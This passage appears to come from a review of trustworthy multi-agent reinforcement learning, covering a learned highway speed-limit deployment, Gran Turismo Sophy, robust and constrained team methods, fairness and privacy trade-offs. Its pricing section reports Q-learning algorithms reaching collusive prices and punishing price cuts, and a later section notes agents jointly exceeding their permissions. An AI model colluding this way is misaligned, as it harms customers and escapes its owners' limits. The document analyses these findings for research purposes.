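The second project was fully multi-agent. Since 8 March 2024, learned agents have set the variable speed limits on 17 miles of the same highway, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*. They describe it as the first field deployment of its kind. Each of 67 overhead signs is an agent that chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph every 30 seconds. By the end of April 2024, the system had made about 10 million decisions, affecting 8 million trips.

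The researchers trained eight agents with MAPPO on a simulated seven-mile stretch, using one shared network. They rewarded the agents for recognising congestion, slowing drivers gradually before they reach it, and keeping speed limits high when the road is clear. They tested the policy in simulation with 34 agents, then moved it to the road without retraining. These steps tested generalisation to a larger team and a new environment, where sensors delivered data every 30 seconds rather than every minute as in training.

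Several rules constrain what the signs display. The first works much like a shield with an agreed order among the agents. The sign furthest along the road chooses first, and each sign before it may show at most 10 mph more than the next one ahead. A driver can therefore see 70, 60, 50 but not 70, 50, 30. Other rules keep certain limits close to the traffic speed, keep limits within each road section's legal maximum, and remove brief rises, so that 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 30, 50.

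The order of these checks matters. Suppose two neighbouring signs both select 70 mph, but the maximum at the second is 55. The 10 mph rule, applied first, changes nothing, and the later correction leaves drivers with 70 followed by 55. This may be allowed, since the 10 mph rule applies only to groups of signs that warn of a slowdown. The traffic centre's software also checks the final limits before posting them. Still, when each rule has its own correction, an engineer has to check the combined result as well as each rule.

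Zhang and colleagues measured how often the signs displayed the policy's choice without a later correction:

| Signs | All day | Peak hours |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| Eastbound, all | 87.3% | 84.3% |
| Westbound, without special maximums | 98.4% | 93.1% |
| Eastbound, without special maximums | 97.5% | 86.6% |

The paper's summary figure of "up to 98%" excludes ten signs with lower legal maximums, which is reasonable because those signs trigger a correction whenever traffic flows freely. It also includes quiet hours, when choosing 70 mph is easy. In the eastbound rush hour, corrections changed more than one decision in eight. The count starts after the 10 mph rule has removed forbidden choices, so it doesn't show how often the network would otherwise have broken that rule.

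Zhang and colleagues also compared sensor readings from the simulation with those from the road. Simulated and real readings differed more than real readings differed from day to day, but the researchers conclude that the policy is robust to this mismatch because corrections remained rare. This shows that the policy still made mostly acceptable choices, which is encouraging, though acceptable choices may not be good ones. The study doesn't report crashes or travel times, so it can't show whether drivers were safer or arrived sooner.

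Smaller physical experiments can compare robustness methods more cleanly than highway tests. Zhang and colleagues tested automated vehicles in a scaled-down city, using policies trained in simulation. Adding noise to observations and actions during training, a simple relative of domain randomisation, cut travel time at a roundabout by 5% compared with training without noise. In a later experiment, training against an adversary did better than training with random noise. The researchers could repeat these runs under nearly the same conditions, which is impossible on a highway.

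### Racing manners as a penalty

*Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, a Sony AI agent that raced some of the world's best human players in a video game. Racing has important but imprecise rules of sportsmanship. Drivers may compete hard for a corner but must not force another car off the track, and human stewards decide who was at fault. A learning algorithm requires a numerical reward at every step, so developers have to express these rules as numbers to train an agent to follow them.

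The researchers therefore turned the norm into penalties. One applied to any collision, regardless of fault, and others applied to particular kinds of contact, such as running into the car ahead. This avoids having to program a steward's judgement, but it changes the norm, because the agent loses reward for being hit even when it has broken no rule of sportsmanship.

A penalty for contact can train an agent to yield to aggressive opponents. As a hypothetical example, suppose overtaking is worth 1, the penalty for contact is 5, and overtaking a fair opponent carries a 10% chance of contact. The expected penalty is 0.5, so the agent overtakes. If an opponent swerves to block, the chance of contact rises to 30% and the expected penalty to 1.5, so the agent stays behind. If the designer lowers the penalty to 3, the agent will challenge the blocker again, but it will also take more risks with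 everyone else.

In July 2021, a team of four Sophy agents lost to four leading human drivers by 86 points to 70. After changes to the network and the training, the agents won the October rematch by 104 to 52. These races tested generalisation because the agents raced people they had not trained against. Race scores don't measure sportsmanship, so judging how well the penalties captured it would require the stewards' view of each incident.

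### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing algorithms can succeed at their own task and leave outsiders to pay for it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated competing firms that set prices by Q-learning. The algorithms could not communicate, and each learned only to raise its own profit. They reached prices above the competitive level. The researchers measured the result by

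profit gain = (profit earned − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If competition would give each firm a profit of 100 and a perfect cartel would give it 200, a firm that earns 180 has a gain of 80%. With two firms, the gain was typically between 70% and 90%. The algorithms also punished price cuts, which is how human cartels hold together. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

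Later work questions how widely this result applies. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) found that the outcome depends on how the algorithms learn. Even algorithms that ignored future profits could reach nearly monopoly prices if they learned only from the prices they charged, but they priced competitively when they also estimated what other prices would have earned. Future punishment can't influence these algorithms, so a high price alone doesn't prove that they have learned a cartel's strategy.

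Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested trained algorithms outside the setting in which they had learned together, and the high prices collapsed. Self-play agents show the same failure to generalise when paired with agents they did not train with. In pricing, this failure benefits customers, but the benefit may not last, because limiting the algorithms' strategies made collusion more robust.

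The field evidence comes from German petrol stations. According to trade publications cited by Clark and Ershov, AI-driven pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins, roughly the difference between the pump price and the cost of the fuel. They had no record of which stations had bought the software, so they treated a station as an adopter if its pricing behaviour showed sudden, lasting changes. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

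Stations may adopt software for reasons that also affect their margins, so a simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to predict adoption at individual stations. Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations that had competitors. In an earlier version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) also found that where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both adopted. The effect probably came through weaker competition, because software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors.

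This doesn't establish that the stations' software learned to collude as Calvano and colleagues' agents did. The researchers observed prices, which could have changed because of a learning algorithm or a fixed rule such as "match any nearby price cut within five minutes". That rule would also raise margins, because a station that cut its price would attract extra customers for only five minutes and so would have little reason to cut. Information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available, as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*.

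The method can also mistake an ordinary change of pricing policy for new software. Its use of headquarters' decisions assumes that they affected margins only through the software, which would be wrong if a brand reorganised its pricing in other ways at the same time. The finding about competition still matters for a trustworthiness standard, because each algorithm might stay within its own limits and satisfy its owner while the group harms customers, whose interests are not part of any algorithm's reward. Detecting this harm requires a measure of customers' interests, such as prices compared with costs, and someone who can observe the whole market.

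### Few cases and no control group

The two highway projects are not fully independent, because they share a road and some researchers, and both developed their policies on simulations or recordings of that road. Together they show that a learned policy can move from a simulator to a busy highway when humans supervise it and fixed rules constrain it. They are weak evidence of how such a policy would perform on a road with snow, different driving habits or fewer sensors.

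Serious accidents are also too rare for a short trial to measure. Suppose 100 cars each drive 40 miles a morning for three mornings, and ordinary drivers crash once every 500,000 miles. The expected number of crashes for ordinary drivers over those 12,000 miles is 0.024. Even a controller that crashed ten times as often would have a 79% chance of finishing the trial without a crash.

The speed-limit system affects enough traffic to provide better evidence. If its 8 million trips averaged 10 miles, the same crash rate would give about 160 crashes in seven weeks. Zhang and colleagues cite a Belgian study in which variable speed limits, without learning, reduced injury crashes by 18%. An 18% reduction in all crashes would mean 29 fewer, which is less than two standard errors in a comparison with an earlier seven-week period. A year of data would probably be enough to detect a reduction of that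 size. But the highway already had a rule-based system, so learning may have a much smaller benefit than variable limits themselves, and one that is harder to detect.

Operators could create a control group by switching between the old and new controllers at random times. They would need to leave a gap after each switch for traffic to settle, and repeat the process over many weeks. This would not require a second highway, and it would separate the controller's effect from weather and roadworks much better than a before-and-after comparison.

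Selection bias also affects the published evidence, because the people who build a system usually decide whether to publish, and a company that quietly withdraws a bad controller has little reason to write a paper about it. The CIRCLES fault log is valuable partly because it records failures. For drone teams, Le and colleagues found that most AI research focuses on applications and technical problems instead of accountability and trustworthiness. Studies can therefore document a successful flight or a faster delivery well without measuring the other requirements.

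### Teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents now divide up work within teams and negotiate with agents that serve other people. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, states that multi-agent reinforcement learning has made progress on avoiding miscoordination, conflict and unwanted collusion, but that these techniques have not yet been carried over to frontier AI systems. It adds that current language-model agents are not trained to handle strategic interactions with competing or hostile agents.

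One partial exception, on a smaller scale, comes from Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025). In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they trained small language models together to cooperate on writing and coding. This shows that the approach can work for language models, but not that it makes a frontier system safer. Tests by Chirra and colleagues suggest that frontier models may need less of this training for some tasks, but the programs they tested only met partners that shared their goal, which is the easier case.

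The guarantees will be harder to transfer than the training. Nobody can list every message one agent might send another and everything the recipient might then do, so a shield can't be built on such a list. A designer can still put firm limits on particular actions, such as making payments or deleting files, as the highway software limits the signs. But these limits don't cover cases where two agents each stay within their permissions and together do something neither was allowed to do.

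The Singapore Consensus gives the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among people but is unsafe among other self-driving cars. The CIRCLES cars came close to that situation, since each ran a policy trained among simulated human drivers and shared a highway with dozens of cars running the same policy. The researchers expected only 1% to 3% of the surrounding vehicles to be automated, so these cars were mostly far apart. The experiment could not show how the policy would behave if half the cars on the road used it.

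## Studies that combine the requirements

A team that passes separate tests of safety, robustness, generalisation and fairness may fail to meet all four requirements at once. The two-robot game is small enough to show exactly how much each added requirement reduces the team's performance.

### What each requirement costs two robots

The first two results below, 3.5 and 3.09, match values that Alatur and colleagues calculated. The other three come from a new, unpublished calculation. As before, the robots take the fast lane with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is 3 − p − q + 3pq, and the expected cost, pq, may not exceed 1/2.

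With a shared coin, the robots earn 3.5 by going fast together on half of all runs and slow together on the rest.

With separate coins, the reward for any given value of pq is highest when p + q is smallest, which happens when p = q. At the limit, p = √½ and the reward is 3 − 1.414 + 1.5 = 3.09.

The steering fault now returns, with an unknown probability of up to 0.1. A robot that chooses the fast lane with probability p may then be in it with a probability as high as 0.1 + 0.9p. To stay within the limit, the robots need (0.1 + 0.9p)² ≤ 1/2, so p can be at most 0.675. At these probabilities the fault raises the reward, so the reward is lowest, at 3 − 1.349 + 1.365 = 3.02, when the fault never occurs. The designer has to plan for two different worst cases, because the cost is highest when the fault probability is 0.1 and the reward is lowest when it is 0.

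The next case removes the fault and lets robot 1 meet a partner that may use any q from 0 to 1. The reward is 3 − p − q(1 − 3p). If p is below 1/3, the worst partner always goes fast, which leaves a reward of 2 + 2p. If p is above 1/3, the worst partner always goes slow, which leaves 3 − p. The guaranteed reward is therefore highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 2.67. The expected cost is then at most 1/3, so the safety limit makes no difference.

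With both difficulties, robot 1 is in the fast lane with a probability between p and 0.1 + 0.9p. Its lowest possible reward is the smaller of 2 + 2p (no fault and a fast partner) and 2.9 − 0.9p (the full fault and a slow partner). These are equal at p = 0.9/2.9, or about 0.31, which guarantees a reward of 2.62. The expected cost is then at most 0.38.

| What must hold, besides the cost limit | Probability of choosing the fast lane | Guaranteed reward |
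|---|---|---|
| Nothing more, with a shared coin | 0.5, always together | 3.50 |
| Nothing more, with separate coins | 0.707 each | 3.09 |
| Any fault up to 0.1 | 0.675 each | 3.02 |
| Any partner | 0.333 for robot 1 | 2.67 |
| Any fault up to 0.1 and any partner | 0.310 for robot 1 | 2.62 |

The unfamiliar partner reduces performance much more than the fault does, mainly because "any partner" covers far more possibilities than "a fault of up to one in ten". The loss would be smaller if the designer could rule out the most extreme partners.

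The table omits fairness because the robots share one reward and so always receive the same amount. Jain's index is therefore 1 whatever they do, and a fairness floor would rule nothing out. If fairness were instead measured by how often each street gets fast service, robot 1 couldn't guarantee it with every partner, because a partner that never goes fast leaves its own street without fast service.

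### Safety and performance under an adversary

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which concerns a single agent, centres on the difference between the worst case for cost and the worst case for reward. For example, if a cart has to drive to a target while balancing a pole, an adversary meant to lower its reward might push it backwards, while one meant to cause an accident would time its pushes to tip the pole.

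Like Li and Azizan's later method for teams, this one looks for the states from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely, but here the agent must be able to do so whatever the adversary does. These states form the maximal robust invariant set. For example, a car that is ten metres from a wall and needs eight metres to stop is safe on a dry road. If the adversary can wet the road and increase the stopping distance to twelve metres, the car is outside the robust set even while the road is dry.

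As in the team method, a safety policy identifies the set and a task policy pursues reward inside it. Here, though, the task policy maximises the worst-case reward, using only actions that keep the agent in the set under any attack. Li, Hu and colleagues proved that both policies converge to the best possible ones if there are finitely many states and actions and every combination of actions has a single outcome.

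They also built a deep-learning version with two trained adversaries, one for each kind of attack, and tested it on the cart, a racing car and a simulated walker. Only this method and a simpler version without the performance adversary stayed safe in all conditions. Two existing safe-learning methods stayed safe without disturbances but not under attack. The full method also got more reward than those two when there was no adversary, so preparing for attacks did not hurt its normal performance. However, the attacks in these tests came from the adversaries trained alongside the new method. A new adversary trained against the finished policy would be a harder test, as the Go experiments showed.

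The theorem applies directly to a team with a central controller, which is effectively one agent with a very large set of actions. Agents that act separately face two further problems. Whether an action is safe may depend on what a teammate does at the same moment, and separate lists of permitted actions can't always represent this. The best task policy may also need to randomise to avoid being predictable, and a team may need a shared source of randomness to do this. Li and Azizan's proof covers agents that act separately, but it doesn't include an adversary.

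A designer could also treat an unfamiliar teammate as the adversary. This would keep robot 1 safe with any partner, but if the two robots must never be in the fast lane together, robot 1 would always have to stay in the slow lane, and the reward it can guarantee would fall to only 2.

### Connected vehicles with faulty readings

*Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) assigns robustness and safety mainly to different layers of a system for connected vehicles. In the upper layer, a version of MAPPO chooses manoeuvres, such as changing lane. An extra critic estimates how badly false readings could affect the result, so the system can learn a robust policy without false readings in training. In the lower layer, a controller plans several steps ahead and uses control barrier functions to keep a safe distance.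 The barrier conditions must hold for every reading error up to a set size.

The researchers tested three connected vehicles in a driving simulator. In one scenario, two human-style drivers ran a red light at a junction, and in the other, one such driver braked suddenly on a highway. The researchers added errors to the data the vehicles received about other cars' positions and speeds. The table shows the junction results over 200 episodes, a quarter of them without added errors.

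| Method | Collisions | Efficiency, no errors | Efficiency, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New controller, robust training | 0 | 162.9 | 161.4 |
| New controller, ordinary training | 0 | 157.9 | 155.7 |
| Simpler controller with a barrier function | 7 | 65.7 | 60.6 |
| Simpler controller without one | 140 | 148.4 | 149.1 |

Robust training made no measurable difference to safety, because the new controller prevented every collision with or without it. It raised efficiency by about 4% at the junction but brought no clear gain on the highway. Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues suggest that planning for the worst case makes vehicles too cautious where the risk is low. They did not test robust training without the barrier functions, so it's unclear whether that alone would have reduced collisions.

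Adding a barrier function to the simpler controller cut its efficiency by more than half. The new controller was both safer and more efficient than the simpler one, with or without the barrier function, so the loss came from the simpler controller rather than the safety requirement.

Zero collisions in 200 episodes is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. The guarantee also holds only when the controller can find an action that satisfies all its conditions. The researchers evidently expected it to fail sometimes, because the vehicles lost reward during training whenever it did.

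### A taxi fleet with a fairness constraint

*A Robust and Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Electric Vehicle Rebalancing Method* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a constraint for fairness instead of safety. Each region of a simulated city is an agent that sends empty electric taxis to neighbouring regions and taxis with low batteries to charging stations. The agents try to minimise the total distance driven while keeping service even across the city. The fairness score compares each region's ratio of passengers to taxis, and its use of charging points, with the citywide figures. The score is the sum of the differences, made negative, so 0 is perfect. The limit for a test period was −500.

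For robustness, He, Wang and colleagues assume that the city follows the expected model 95% of the time and may do anything the other 5%. They search separately for the models that make distance and fairness worst. The algorithm penalises unfairness with an adjustable weight, so it has the same weakness as other Lagrangian methods for agents that act independently. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) addresses the related problem that uncertainty about the model can undermine strong duality even for one agent.

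In a test city whose demand patterns differed from the training city's, robust training reduced distance by 19.6% and improved the fairness score by 75.8% compared with the same constrained method without robustness. (The paper's abstract swaps these percentages.) Robustness and fairness therefore supported each other. A policy that fits the wrong model can send taxis where nobody needs them, which adds unnecessary distance and leaves other places short of taxis.

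A comparison with other methods is less flattering:

| Method | Distance (thousands) | Fairness score | Orders served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust learning with a fairness constraint | 206 | −292 | 99.8% |
| Robust learning with fairness in the reward | 198 | −1,812 | 93.1% |
| MADDPG | 194 | −680 | 85.1% |
| Conventional constrained optimisation | 188 | −383 | 93.1% |
| Equal chance of staying or going to each neighbour | 215 | −409 | 99.7% |

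The stated aim was to minimise distance within the fairness limit. Conventional optimisation did this best, meeting the limit with 9% less distance than the new method. The new method served more passengers, which is probably more important, but its objective did not include the number served. A simple rule that spreads taxis evenly also met the limit and served almost as many, with only 4% more distance. The poor result for putting fairness in the reward comes from a single weight, and another weight might have done much better.

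### TRIDENT and the case against separate modules

*TRIDENT* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that meeting several requirements by combining a separate module for each fails because errors pass from one module to the next. Its example is drones that relay video from a disaster area. Each drone makes a discrete choice of server and a continuous choice of what fraction of its computing to send there. It must also stay within its limits during training, in an environment that largely follows known physics.

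Meng and colleagues describe a cycle of three errors:

1. Standard gradient methods can't adjust a discrete choice directly, so they replace it with a blend of the options. A setting called the temperature determines how blurred the blend is. The blend biases the gradient, and a safety update based on a biased gradient may not reduce the cost.
2. A safety critic that doesn't know the physics misjudges the cost of servers it has rarely tried. The safety update then corrects the policy in the wrong way.
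3. Adding a physics formula to the reward supplies that knowledge but also changes the task. The agent may then settle on one server and stop using the others.

Meng and colleagues' main lemma bounds how much a constraint violation can grow in one update by the sum of three terms, one for each error. They conclude that any simple combination of modules accumulates violations in proportion to the number of updates, but an upper bound can't establish that. The sum doesn't demonstrate a cycle either, because no term feeds into another. The researchers also report that a simple combination they tried was unstable and often worse than its parts, but they give no figures.

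TRIDENT addresses each error by correcting the gradient, replacing the penalty on cost with a condition that should shrink any violation at every update, and putting the physics formula in the critic instead of the reward. The last change is a good idea because the critic can learn to correct the formula's inaccuracies without changing the agents' objective.

The gradient correction is weaker than its theorem claims. It combines the gradient G at the current temperature τ with the gradient at a fixed reference temperature τ₀:

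corrected gradient = (1 + λ)G(τ) − λG(τ₀), where λ = τ/(τ₀ − τ)

If G(τ) is roughly G₀ + τG₁ + τ²G₂, the G₁ terms cancel and the remaining error is −ττ₀G₂. Because τ₀ is fixed, this error shrinks in proportion to τ, not τ², as the theorem states. With τ₀ = 1 and τ = 0.1, its size is 0.1 × G₂ instead of about 0.01 × G₂. Moving the reference temperature along with the current one would fix this. For example, if τ₀ is always 2τ, the error is −2τ²G₂.

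The safety theorem also assumes that the temperature keeps falling towards zero, but in the experiments it stops at 0.1, so some bias remains however long training continues. Even when the theorem's assumptions hold, violations can still occur. The theorem bounds their total after K updates by a multiple of √K, so the average violation per update shrinks, but the total may keep growing.

In the simulated drone task, TRIDENT's violation score was 1.4, compared with 5.9 for MACPO and 31.0 for the unconstrained method MADDPG. Its reward of −4.68 was 13.5% better than MADDPG's. Meng and colleagues describe this as a gain over the strongest unconstrained method, but that was FACMAC, which TRIDENT beat by 7.7%. In a simulated junction task, TRIDENT had no collisions during training and earned a reward of 47.8, while a shield also prevented collisions but earned 39.8. They also state that MACPO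 keeps its old policy when it can't find a safe update, although Gu and colleagues gave MACPO a recovery step for that situation. If the comparison left this step out, it was unfair to MACPO.

Removing one part of TRIDENT at a time shows which parts matter most for safety:

| Version | Reward | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −4.68 | 1.4 |
| Without the gradient correction | −4.95 | 2.1 |
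| With a price on cost instead of the safety condition | −4.74 | 8.3 |
| Without physics | −5.12 | 1.8 |
| With physics in the reward | −5.03 | 2.6 |

Most of the improvement in safety comes from the safety condition. Including physics in the reward led to more violations than leaving physics out entirely, which supports the third part of the argument. But these results don't show that the errors reinforce one another. Showing that would require removing two parts together and finding that this does more damage than the sum of removing each one alone.

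TRIDENT is of limited use for a combined standard. It gives some evidence that one module can harm another, but physics and mixed action types are features of a task rather than requirements for trustworthiness. The experiments don't test robustness, fairness or performance with unfamiliar partners.

### Privacy and faulty participants

In distributed learning, many participants train one shared model by sending updates to a server. Guerraoui and colleagues reported in 2021 that differential privacy conflicts with tolerance of Byzantine participants in this setting. The conflict matters for teams of agents that pool what they learn, although the research concerns distributed learning in general.

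Fault tolerance relies on honest reports being close together, and the random noise added to protect data spreads them out. For example, three honest participants might all want to raise a number by 10, while two faulty ones report 1,000. If the server takes the median of the reports, it gets 10, and the faulty participants have no influence. If the honest participants add noise before reporting, they might send 4, 11 and 15 instead. The median of all five reports is then 15, but it would be 11 without the faulty ones.

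Recruiting more participants doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one in ten is faulty and always reports a very high number, and the honest reports have normally distributed noise. The median then settles about 0.14 standard deviations too high, whether there are a hundred participants or a million. If everyone were honest, this error would shrink towards zero as more participants joined. Large models make the problem worse because every parameter needs noise. With a million parameters and noise of 0.01 in each, a typical report is about 10 units from its true position (0.01 × √1,000,000), so a harmful update can more easily go unnoticed.

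*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) describes a conflict between three aims: privacy, fault tolerance and accuracy. In a later reply, *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026), Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues accept that the trilemma holds for optimisation error, which is how far training falls short of the best fit to the data. They show that it doesn't always hold for generalisation error, which is the gap between results on the training data and on new data. The effect of strengthening privacy on this error depends on how much noise there already is. It makes generalisation worse when privacy is weak, but better when privacy is already strong.

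The proof uses stability, which measures how much the trained model changes if one training example changes. Heavy noise can make a model depend less on any one example. But a model with a small generalisation error can still be bad, since one that ignored its training data would do equally badly on old and new examples. The finding therefore narrows the conflict but doesn't provide strong privacy, fault tolerance and high accuracy together. It also covers only generalisation to new data, not to unfamiliar partners.

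### Efficiency, comfort and fairness

*The Optimization Trilemma* (Nikolíc, Zuziak and Pournaras, 2026) studies a conflict between the good of a whole system, the comfort of its members and how evenly they share the discomfort. It uses decentralised optimisation rather than reinforcement learning. Each agent has a short list of ready-made plans, such as times to run household appliances, each with a discomfort score. The agents are arranged in a tree, where proposals travel up and decisions to accept or reject them travel back down.

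Each agent chooses plans to minimise a weighted sum of three costs: inefficiency, average discomfort and unfairness. Inefficiency is how unevenly demand is spread, for example over a day. Unfairness is the standard deviation of discomfort, which agents can calculate from two running totals:

unfairness = √(K/N − (k/N)²)

Here N is the number of agents, k is the sum of their discomfort scores and K is the sum of the squared scores. If three agents have scores of 1, 2 and 6, then k = 9, K = 41 and unfairness is 2.16. The same totals give Jain's index, k²/(NK), which is 0.66. Agents can therefore measure fairness without sharing a list of everyone's scores, although an agent at the bottom of the tree still reveals its score to the agent above it.

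The researchers tested 5,600 electricity users, 1,000 cyclists in a bike-sharing scheme and 1,000 artificial agents. They gave equal weight to efficiency and fairness and none to comfort, and the costs settled within 35 rounds. Unfairness fell sharply for electricity but hardly changed in the other two cases. The cyclists' discomfort was fairly even from the start, so there was little to improve. The paper's conclusion contradicts these results by presenting the bicycle data as a prominent success for fairness.

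The way the data define discomfort also affects how the electricity result should be interpreted. Each user's preferred schedule has a discomfort score of 0, and the nine alternatives all score between 0.93 and 0.99. Moving everyone to an alternative would make discomfort almost equal across users, but also almost as high as possible. The standard deviation would be low both in this case and if everyone were comfortable, so a system that uses it also needs to give some weight to comfort.

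Choosing the weights is difficult too. The researchers tried 5,151 combinations and found that inefficiency dominated most of them because its values were much larger. For the cyclists, only 17 of the resulting solutions were on the Pareto frontier, where no other solution found is better on one measure without being worse on another. The study shows that thousands of agents can take fairness into account with little overhead, but it tests fairness against efficiency and comfort, not against safety, robustness or generalisation.

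### The six pairs

The table collects the evidence for each pair of requirements. Its last column lists gaps in the studies discussed here, though other researchers may have worked on some of these gaps.

| Pair | Direct evidence | Helped or conflicted? | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and robustness | Li, Hu and colleagues (one agent); Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues (vehicles) | Compatible in simulation, sometimes with higher reward | A proof for agents that act separately under attack |
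| Safety and generalisation | Du and colleagues' teams of up to 96 agents | Partial conflict: collisions per agent rose above the training limit | Safety limits with unfamiliar partners |
| Safety and ethical constraints | Two-robot calculation only | Both can hold, but within a narrow range | A trained team with a safety limit and a fairness floor |
| Robustness and generalisation | Vehicles in a scaled-down city; Li and colleagues' 13 disturbances | Training with noise helped the move from simulation, but robustness to one kind of disturbance did not ensure robustness to another | New partners and disturbances together |
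| Robustness and ethical constraints | He, Wang and colleagues (fairness); Boudou and colleagues (privacy) | Helped fairness; conflicted with privacy and accuracy | Fairness, privacy and robustness in one team |
| Generalisation and ethical constraints | Boudou and colleagues (new data); two-robot calculation | Privacy helped or hurt, depending on its level; no useful fairness floor can hold with every partner | Fairness in trained teams with unfamiliar partners |

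Safety and robustness are the pair with the strongest evidence, but a system that has one doesn't automatically have the other. The attacks in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* made teams with safety constraints less safe while the teams' rewards looked normal. Some other studies come close to testing two requirements together. Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested agents with new partners in new kitchens but set no safety limit, and FairTest found unfair episodes without checking whether they were also unsafe. None of these studies tests all four requirements on one system.

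### Which conflicts are unavoidable?

A conflict is mathematical if no policy could avoid it. Adding a condition can never raise the best reward a team can guarantee, and often lowers it, as the two-robot table shows. Some combinations of conditions are impossible to meet. No policy can keep an agent safe if it starts outside the robust invariant set, and robot 1 can't guarantee both streets a fair share of fast service with every partner. The trilemma for private, fault-tolerant learning is also mathematical. Better algorithms can't remove these conflicts, but a designer can sometimes change the problem by giving the agents a shared coin, ruling out implausible partners or having a trusted component combine the reports before adding the noise.

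Other conflicts come from current methods. A safety rule cut the efficiency of the vehicles with the simpler controller by more than half, and a better controller recovered all of the loss. Robust training made the taxi fleet both fairer and more efficient. An extra requirement can't raise the best possible guarantee, but trained teams seldom reach the best possible policy, so the requirement can still improve the policy they learn, even if it would slightly restrict a perfect one.

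One system that meets two requirements at full performance proves that they are compatible in that task, but failed attempts don't prove that they conflict, because the algorithms may just have been poor. TRIDENT's evidence about interfering modules therefore doesn't prove a conflict. Neither do Du and colleagues' results, since their larger teams broke the limit used in training but nothing shows that a better-trained team would have to.
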